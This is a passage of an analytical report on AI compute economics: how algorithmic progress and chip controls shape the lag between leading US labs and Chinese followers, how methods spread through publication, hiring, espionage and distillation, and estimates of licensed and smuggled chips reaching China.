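The evidence for this explanation is thin. The LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, and it stops in 2023. Ho also points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, beyond the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm have brought perhaps another tenfold gain since 2018, but that estimate relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues' work. Moonshot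 claims that K3 gets 2.5 times as much from its compute as K2, a model about a year older, and that gain is also nearer the low end of the range.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the consequences with two functions. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of compute b, which produces a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

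Hardware (f_h) and algorithms (f_a) both improve over time. As they do, reaching a given level of performance takes less investment (the access effect that Heim and Huang invoked), and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

They illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, each with a fixed annual budget. At first none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large developer gets X, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large developer has moved on to something better, and as the biggest spender it still reaches each new capability first.

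The example assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone has equal access to new methods, and that people use only models they have trained themselves. In practice, spending has grown fastest at the largest companies, and the leaders have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Both trends favour the leaders, but publishing weights favours followers because it gives a capability to people who could never have trained the model.

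### A worked example

The same reasoning can give a lag in months. The inputs here are illustrative. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, and every developer's compute grows fourfold. Effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same methods but a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown tenfold:

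lag = log(10) / log(12) ≈ 0.93 years, or about 11 months

If copying cuts the follower's disadvantage to 3.3-fold, the lag is log(3.3) / log(12), or about 6 months. More generally,

lag in years = log(D) / log(a × c)

where D is the follower's disadvantage in effective compute, a is the yearly gain from better methods and c is the yearly growth in compute.

The leaders could plausibly increase their compute fourfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* reports that compute for the largest training runs grew at that rate over the past decade, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is also growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports slower growth in the computing power of all AI chips sold, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

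| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain from methods | Lag with a tenfold disadvantage, in months | Lag with a 3.3-fold disadvantage, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (no gain) | 19.9 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.3 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 11.1 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 50 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 13.7 | 7.1 |

Faster progress shortens the lag in every row but does not bring the follower any closer to the leader in effective compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is tenfold behind whether it needs 20 months or five to make up the gap. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that a follower has overcome a shortage of chips.

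By the same formula, chip controls that halve a follower's compute add log(2) / log(12) years to its lag, or a little over three months. If methods bring a tenfold gain instead of a threefold one, the same cut adds a little over two months. To add a full year, controls would have to cut the follower's compute twelvefold in the first case and fortyfold in the second.

DeepSeek offers a rough check of the formula. According to the leaked minutes, it has about a twentieth of the American leaders' computing power and is 12 to 18 months behind them. With D at 20 and growth of twelvefold a year, the formula gives a lag of 14.5 months, which matches well. But the minutes are unconfirmed, and they cover all of DeepSeek's computing power, not just the part used for training.

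Working backwards from measured lags is less informative because the result depends on the growth rate, and the range of current estimates includes both twelvefold and fortyfold growth a year. At twelvefold growth, a lag of six and a half months implies a 3.8-fold disadvantage, so a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute must have made up much of the difference by copying or ingenuity. At fortyfold growth, the same lag implies a 7.4-fold disadvantage, so the laboratory needed to make up little of the difference.

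All of this assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the follower's compute tripled each year while the leader's quadrupled, the lag would lengthen by about 1.4 months every year.

### When a lasting lead does not help

Leaders can lose their advantage in performance while keeping their advantage in compute, because of what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a much larger budget would barely improve them now.

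Suppose the leader's odds of completing a task are always ten times the follower's. When the leader succeeds half the time, the follower succeeds 9% of the time. When the leader reaches 99%, the follower reaches 91%, and when the leader reaches 99.9%, the follower reaches 99%. The leader's odds are still ten times the follower's, but for most purposes the two models are now equally good.

Even then, a leader may keep its customers, for example because they already use its other products. In direct contests such as financial trading, a tiny performance advantage can also be worth a great deal. These are reasons to expect American companies to stay profitable, but they have little to do with safety.

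For some dangers, the leader's advantage hardly matters. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen needs a model good enough for that task, whether or not a laboratory elsewhere has a better one. A better model helps defenders only if it can prevent the harm, which is less likely in biology than in cybersecurity. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Such tools can also take little compute to train. An early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed.

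The performance effect therefore supports controls meant to preserve an American lead, but it does little to justify controls meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from the public, because the access effect alone determines when that ability spreads.

### Whether ingenuity can make up for a tenfold deficit

In April 2026 Ho asked whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete at the frontier. Such gaps are common. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. Ho judged each possible remedy by whether it helps poorer laboratories more than richer ones, since an improvement available to both leaves the gap unchanged.

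Followers have no advantage over leaders in inventing better methods. A shortage of chips pushes a laboratory to save compute and perhaps to take more risks. But testing whether a method works at large scale requires a lot of compute, and the richest companies also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

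Reproducing the leaders' methods helps more, though leaders can borrow from followers too. But even a laboratory that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. If followers get every new method three months late, the 11-month lag in the worked example becomes about 12.4 months. The increase is smaller than three months because the follower's compute keeps growing in the meantime.

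Ho thought training on a stronger model's outputs was the only remedy that clearly favours followers. He guessed that it narrows the gap several-fold, which is roughly the 3.3-fold case above. He concluded that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole deficit, though he did not rule it out.

Later events fit this conclusion, because Moonshot has come close to the leaders without overtaking them on general ability. But the dispute over Moonshot's chips makes it hard to treat its success as evidence for or against Ho's estimate.

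### What people can run at home

The access effect also reaches ordinary consumers, if they run models that others trained. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming chip costing under $2,500, could run models about as good as frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

The researchers first calculated that the largest model that would fit in the chip's memory had about 40 billion parameters, with each weight compressed to four bits. They then fitted one trend line to the best models of that size and another to the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

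| Test | Average lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index | 6.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 |

The longest lag, which came from the test in which people choose between answers, may be the most realistic. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. Tuning a model for the preferences of many users is harder.

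The estimate also assumes short tasks, with about 8,000 tokens in memory. Reasoning models often generate 20,000 tokens, which would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters. However, the best small models were catching up with the frontier in user preference ratings, gaining 125 points a year while frontier models gained 80.

Since then the best open models have become too large for home computers. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of more than 40 such gaming chips even at four bits per parameter. Anyone who wants to run the most capable open model now has to rent or buy a small cluster, so the lag of three to seven months for open models in general doesn't apply to models that run on a single gaming chip.

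Training at home is much further off. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A single H100, a data-centre chip, can do about 10²² FLOP in four months, and training GPT-4 took about a thousand times that. If better methods cut the compute needed for training threefold each year, they would close a thousandfold gap in about six years. At a tenfold yearly rate, they would close it in three. Closing the gap would take longer if many of the gains appear only at large scale.

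### Compute after training

Developers used to put most of their effort into improving a model before release. Reasoning models can also do better after release if they reason for longer. On some benchmarks, the first reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, but they cost more to run.

This gives leaders a second use for their chips. A developer pays to train a model once, but it pays for reasoning every time someone gives the model a task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that the hardest new tasks often need long outputs and many steps. Two countries with the same model could therefore get different results if one can afford to run it for longer.

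The access effect applies here too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget for running models could afford the leader's present volume of work in 12 to 17 months without spending more, though the leader would probably be attempting harder tasks by then.

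Newer chips may widen this advantage. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Recent chips are evidently much better at running agents than their rated speed suggests. If so, a country that has to rely on older chips is further behind in running agents than its raw computing power would indicate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

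Leaders can also use their best models to improve the next ones. In April, Ho thought the gains from this were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though he expected that to change within a few years.

METR examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but said this share was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

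The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

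How efficiency gains affect the lag depends on whether followers get them too. In the worked example, doubling the pace of progress turns a twelvefold yearly gain into a 144-fold one. If followers received every new method immediately, the lag would fall from 11 months to under six, and their disadvantage would stay tenfold. If they received none of the extra gains, their disadvantage would grow from tenfold to 120-fold within a year. Yet the lag would grow by only about two weeks in that year, because the leader would have passed the followers' new level just after speeding up. After another year, the lag would reach almost 18 months. Someone who watched only the lag in months would therefore notice very late that the leader was pulling ahead.

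Public comparisons could also miss the acceleration because it is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are counted, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Followers will probably receive only part of the gains, because they can rent public models to help with their research but not the stronger ones that Anthropic uses internally. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing what drives the speedup "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. His worry implies that rivals could copy the methods if they knew them.

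Automated research also needs chips. OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. A follower short of chips would have to divide them among research agents, experiments and customers, so chip controls could slow its discovery of new methods as well as its training runs, an effect the worked example leaves out.

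It is unclear how far the process can go. Ho expects a shortage of compute to hold it back, because new methods often have to be tested at full scale. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of automated researchers could be limited by the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and had little confidence in the conclusion.

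## How methods and capabilities pass from leading labs to followers

A leader's better methods widen its lead only until followers get them. Followers can read about a method, work it out for themselves, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. They can also train on the outputs of the leader's model without learning how the leader built it. Chip controls do little to stop most of these transfers, although a follower usually still needs chips to use what it learns.

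### Publication

The leading American developers now reveal few of the details a competitor would need, but they still release test scores, safety reports and some research. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the criteria also changed. Companies disclosed especially little about training data and compute.

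Companies also keep more secret when the stakes are higher. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other was on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither put any working system at risk. In December the company announced weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on, and this time it withheld its methods.

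A leading company's method doesn't stay secret for long if a follower finds the same method and publishes it, as DeepSeek did with R1. Other followers can then build on the published work, and so can the leaders, as Epoch AI points out. Published weights alone reveal less than a good technical report. They show how large a model is and how its parts fit together, but not what data the developer used or which experiments failed.

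Chip controls have no effect on publication. A ban on publishing certain methods would slow their spread, but an American ban would not apply to DeepSeek or Moonshot. This is one reason MIRI wants limits on research to be international.

### Independent rediscovery

Knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to justify looking for it. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would be worth $50 million if it worked. With a 10% chance of success, its expected value is $5 million, and a sensible laboratory leaves it alone. Then a competitor succeeds. The chance of success might now look more like 60%, and even if coming second halves the prize to $25 million, the project is worth $15 million. (These figures are invented.)

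Followers have sometimes reproduced or nearly reproduced a leading lab's advance within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though little about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. OpenAI had given them a hint by saying that o1 learned through reinforcement learning.

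The number of followers matters as well. If each of n laboratories has the same chance of success every month, would need m months on average, and works independently, then

average time until the first one succeeds = m / n

If six laboratories, working independently, would each need 18 months on average to discover a secret method, the first should succeed after about three months. If that laboratory publishes, the other five have the method too. The wait would actually be longer, because laboratories try similar ideas and fail for similar reasons, but a method that could be kept secret from one competitor may still be discovered when there are six.

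On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, or how far apart the discoveries were. Both companies are at the frontier and have plenty of computing power, so this shows that leading labs can make similar discoveries at about the same time, but it is weaker evidence that a lab with a tenth of the chips could do the same.

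The case also shows that a government can do little by silencing one company. The National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They are probably right, but withholding the details still gives defenders some time. Other laboratories now know that there is something to find, but not which algorithm to attack.

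Keeping methods secret slows rediscovery only somewhat, because releasing a product proves that it can be built. Chip controls may slow rediscovery a little further. MiniMax and Zhipu spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that they still have to do a lot of searching for methods themselves.

### Researchers who change jobs

Much of what a laboratory's staff know is never written down, including which promising ideas failed. They take that knowledge with them when they leave.

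The best-known study of DeepSeek's staff suggests that the company depended little on people with American experience. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back to China. The study tracked institutional affiliations, which are better evidence of where people trained than of whether they brought secrets from a company like OpenAI.

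Epoch AI says that researchers move from frontier companies to poorer ones, such as the French developer Mistral, and from poorer companies to frontier ones. It also says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. China still has many researchers at home. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the Carnegie Endowment sampled authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 41% worked in China in 2025 and 34% in the United States.

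Chip controls don't affect the spread of knowledge through researchers who change jobs, except that a chip shortage might make Chinese laboratories less attractive to ambitious researchers. Secrecy rules have limited reach, because a company can sue over stolen documents much more easily than over what somebody remembers, and California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Immigration rules could matter more, because if the United States made it harder for Chinese researchers to stay, more of them would presumably take their knowledge home.

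### Espionage

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The case shows that an insider could take a great deal from one of the world's richest technology companies, but not that any Chinese laboratory built a better model as a result.

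Ding took designs, which a follower would still have to turn into working hardware. Stolen weights are useful immediately, and even those of K3, one of the largest models whose size is public, would fit on an ordinary external hard drive at four bits per parameter.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five levels of security. The third level should stop criminal gangs and many insiders. The fifth should withstand the most capable states, and Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach it without years of work and help from national security agencies. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) reports that in late 2026 the Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at level three or slightly below, which would mean that they can resist ordinary attacks but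 not espionage by foreign states. This assessment of their vulnerability is not evidence that anyone has stolen a model from them.

Better security would slow this route directly. Chip controls would only limit how many copies of a stolen model somebody could run.

### How distillation works

When a language model writes, it first assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give 90% to Canberra and 6% to Sydney. In classic distillation, a smaller student model learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. For each token, training reduces

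Σ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero when the two agree exactly.

Outsiders who use a closed model usually see only the text it produces, in this case the word "Canberra". They train the student to make that word more likely by reducing −log q(Canberra). This gives the student less information per token, so some researchers object to calling it distillation, but the name remains in use.

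A developer can also use the stronger model as an assistant. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says most distillation is fairly benign, with developers using many tokens to clean and refine data they already have. Others ask the stronger model to write practice tasks or to grade their own model's answers during reinforcement learning. All of this is generally legal, and American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model against its terms, often through fake accounts.

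### How much capability outputs can transfer

DeepSeek ran the clearest public test of training one model on another's outputs. It used its own model, R1, to produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained small open models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on them.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
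| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B model kept most of R1's ability with about a twentieth of its total parameters. The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on easier maths problems, but its GPQA score was not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. A small model can learn a way of working through problems, but it can store fewer facts than a large one.

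DeepSeek also trained the 32B model with reinforcement learning alone, but this worked less well than having it learn from R1. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% when trained on R1's outputs.

Earlier attempts to train models on another model's outputs were much less successful. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Increasing the data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely improved a 13-billion-parameter model on tests of knowledge, coding and maths. The models picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Training on R1's outputs probably worked much better because there were far more of them and they included long chains of reasoning. The value of that reasoning for training is also why OpenAI and Anthropic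 hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and why the campaigns they complain about try to recover it.

Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving in compute is based on a few comparisons. The R1 experiment alone suggests a larger saving, since Qwen would otherwise have needed several times as much pre-training compute to do as well on GPQA and orders of magnitude more to do as well on MATH, but those are narrow tests. Across a wider range of tests, Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, though distillation was only one of several methods behind that result. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini comes close to GPT-5, which human voters preferred only about 56% of the time. The estimate is only a weak guess because none of these comparisons measures compute directly.

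Distillation has limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use. Learning to act in complicated environments usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower must still build the practice environments and pay for the training. The White House also acknowledges, in a memorandum quoted by Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

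### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

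In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and reported much larger numbers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The counts cover different periods, so daily averages give a fairer comparison.

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Daily average in the September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
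| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have got 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, when around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges would contain more than a trillion tokens, about 8% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. But not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it already had.

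The US government has largely adopted the companies' account. In a memorandum to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable, as The Next Web reported, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to publish a list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

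In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies and said that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The advisory also said that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies inferred this and gave no direct evidence of state involvement.

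Problems with timing and attribution are reasons for caution about what the accusations prove. The advisory says that DeepSeek's campaign helped to train V3 and R1, but nearly all the models it lists as targets, from Claude 3.7 to GPT-5, came out after the original R1, so their outputs could have helped only later versions. OpenAI's case against Moonshot has a similar problem. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* reports that OpenAI detected about 16,000 suspicious requests on 24 and 25 July. Moonshot had already launched K3 on 16 July. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*, OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and could not tell whether one group was behind all of it.

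The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with these laboratories, and Anthropic has used its findings to argue for chip controls. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies face widespread accusations of training on others' work without permission. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound".

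Some evidence of distillation comes from sources other than the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. One group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to create 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. TecnoAndroid describes a study which found that K3 reproduces parts of Claude's and GPT's reasoning far more readily than comparable models do. This suggests that K3's training data included such text, but it doesn't show how the text got there or how much it helped.

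Followers may train on some of a leading lab's model outputs by accident when they collect web pages, and banning their accounts would not prevent this. In the *Nature* version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

There is good reason to believe that Chinese developers distil American models on a large scale, but public evidence does not settle how much this explains their success. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside the developers' own advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

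### Whether anyone can stop distillation

EconoTimes reports Anthropic's claim that its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect by 90–99% while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.1% of requests. If this is accurate, a company can do a lot to limit distillation without any new law. But the figure covers only data taken through Anthropic's own service, and developers can use other sources. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. GLM-5.3 was still good at hacking.

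Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, in which case the model's American developer sees only what looks like an ordinary customer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers such purchases harder to stop than direct querying. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records from data vendors and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reselling service.

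Withholding a model from the public protects it better against distillation, though it costs the developer revenue. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Open models are also exposed to the classic form of distillation, because anyone who downloads one can read all of its output probabilities and train another model to match them.

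Anthropic argues that chip controls also help limit distillation, because distilling on a large scale takes advanced chips. This argument is weak for distillation itself, since the American company's chips produce the answers that the follower trains on, and training V3 on 100 billion extra tokens would have added less than 1% to the compute of its main run. The argument is stronger for the training before and after distillation, because a follower needs a good base model for distillation to be worth much, and reinforcement learning afterwards.

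Distillation may even make up for a shortage of the chips a lab needs to serve its customers. Anthropic says that in one ten-day period Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. If so, Moonshot was using American data centres to serve some of its customers.

### How the routes compare

Publication and rediscovery are the best-documented routes, and they probably explain why no important method has stayed with one company for long. But they help leaders as well as followers. Espionage could transfer the most at once, although the public record mostly covers the risk of theft rather than actual thefts. Researchers who change jobs certainly spread knowledge, but DeepSeek's staff, mostly trained in China, suggest that a follower can do without many such hires. Distillation, which means training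 a model on another model's answers, most clearly favours followers, because a leader has little to learn from a weaker model.

Chip controls mainly limit a follower's compute, while the routes described here help it use that compute more efficiently. In the earlier worked example, copying cut a follower's disadvantage from tenfold to 3.3-fold and its lag from 11 months to about six. If distillation accounts for all of that improvement, ending it would set the follower back about five months, as much as losing two thirds of its chips. Halving its chips would set it back only about three months. Enforcement would achieve less than the five-month setback, since nobody expects to end distillation completely.

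A regime that controls only chips therefore leaves open most of the ways followers catch up, and its effect can shrink even without chip smuggling. It still has some effect, because a follower with the right method and plenty of copied data needs chips to train its own model, unless it can use stolen or published weights. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends that the government address distillation and access to chips together. That makes sense if the goal is to preserve a lead over China. It would help keep a dangerous capability from the public only until some developer published a model that had it.

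## How much restricted computing power China obtains

How much chip controls slow Chinese developers depends on how many chips still get through, and nobody knows that number precisely. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. This unit is a better measure of a chip's usefulness for training models than for running finished ones. Nvidia's H20, for example, counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but its unusually fast memory may make it better than the H100 for serving users.

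### Licensed sales

At the start of 2026, legal imports looked likely to become China's main source of new AI chips. The US government had just agreed to license exports of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. In one forecast, China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s that year, and H200s would supply about 60% of it. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 H100s, so that share amounts to about 480,000 H200s.

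Few of the H200s reached mainland China. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If "several" means three to six, the mainland received about a tenth of what the forecast implied. Nvidia's accounts suggest a similar number. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. A server with eight H200s had cost roughly $300,000 in China a year earlier. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 H200s, though some may have stayed in Hong Kong.

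The low imports of 2026 are poor evidence of how well American controls work, because the main obstacle was the Chinese government. The US licences reportedly allowed each approved buyer up to 100,000 chips, provided that shipments to China stayed below half of what went to American customers. But China's state planning agency approves every purchase separately, and it wants companies to keep most of the chips off the mainland to protect Chinese chipmakers. Hong Kong doesn't have enough data centre power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need 750 megawatts, and the city's data centres have about 581 in total.

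Earlier legal sales were larger. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up every known purchase since 2020 and gets about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly half of that came from 1.5 million H20s and a quarter from H800s. The RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card, may be the next chip to sell widely within US limits. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is almost twice what China spent on H20s.

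### Smuggling and the enforcement record

Smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI made two calculations. The first, which gave about 530,000, added up the chips that indictments and press investigations said had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, which gave about 700,000, multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by what each sells in a year. Zakaria's estimate, 452,000, is lower mainly because he assumed that fewer of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

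The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks authorities and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of the trade. If half of the alleged total reached China, the true amount would be about 175,000 H100-equivalents at the highest detection rate and 1.4 million at the lowest.

Nearly nine tenths of the alleged total also comes from two cases, neither of which had been proved in court when Epoch AI wrote. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of Super Micro, a US server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025. According to GZERO Media, the accused allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers.

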